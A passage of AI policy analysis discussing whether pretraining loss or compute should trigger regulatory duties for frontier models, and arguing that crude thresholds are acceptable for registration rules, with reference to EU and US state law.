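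OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that shared safety standards be based on pretraining loss. Unlike raw compute, loss would reflect better data and designs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values it as a research tool but objects that it misses reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. That would make loss a poor legal trigger, at least until outsiders can measure it on a common dataset.

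### The case for a rough filter

A threshold can be fairly crude if it only selects which models officials look at. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules that restrict what developers may do from rules that make them register or document a model. Restrictions need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time. If a registration rule covers a company it shouldn't, the main harm is some extra paperwork.

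This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but a much weaker one to the complaint that they miss dangerous models, because officials may never look at a model below the threshold. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below its threshold. The US state laws set a higher threshold and lack an equivalent power.

The defence also supports different thresholds for different duties. A low threshold makes sense when developers only have to file a short notice, with capability tests to follow, as Heim and Koessler proposed. By the end of 2028, the EU's AI Office could probably read notices for 165 models with its present staff of about 145, but it could not properly evaluate them all.
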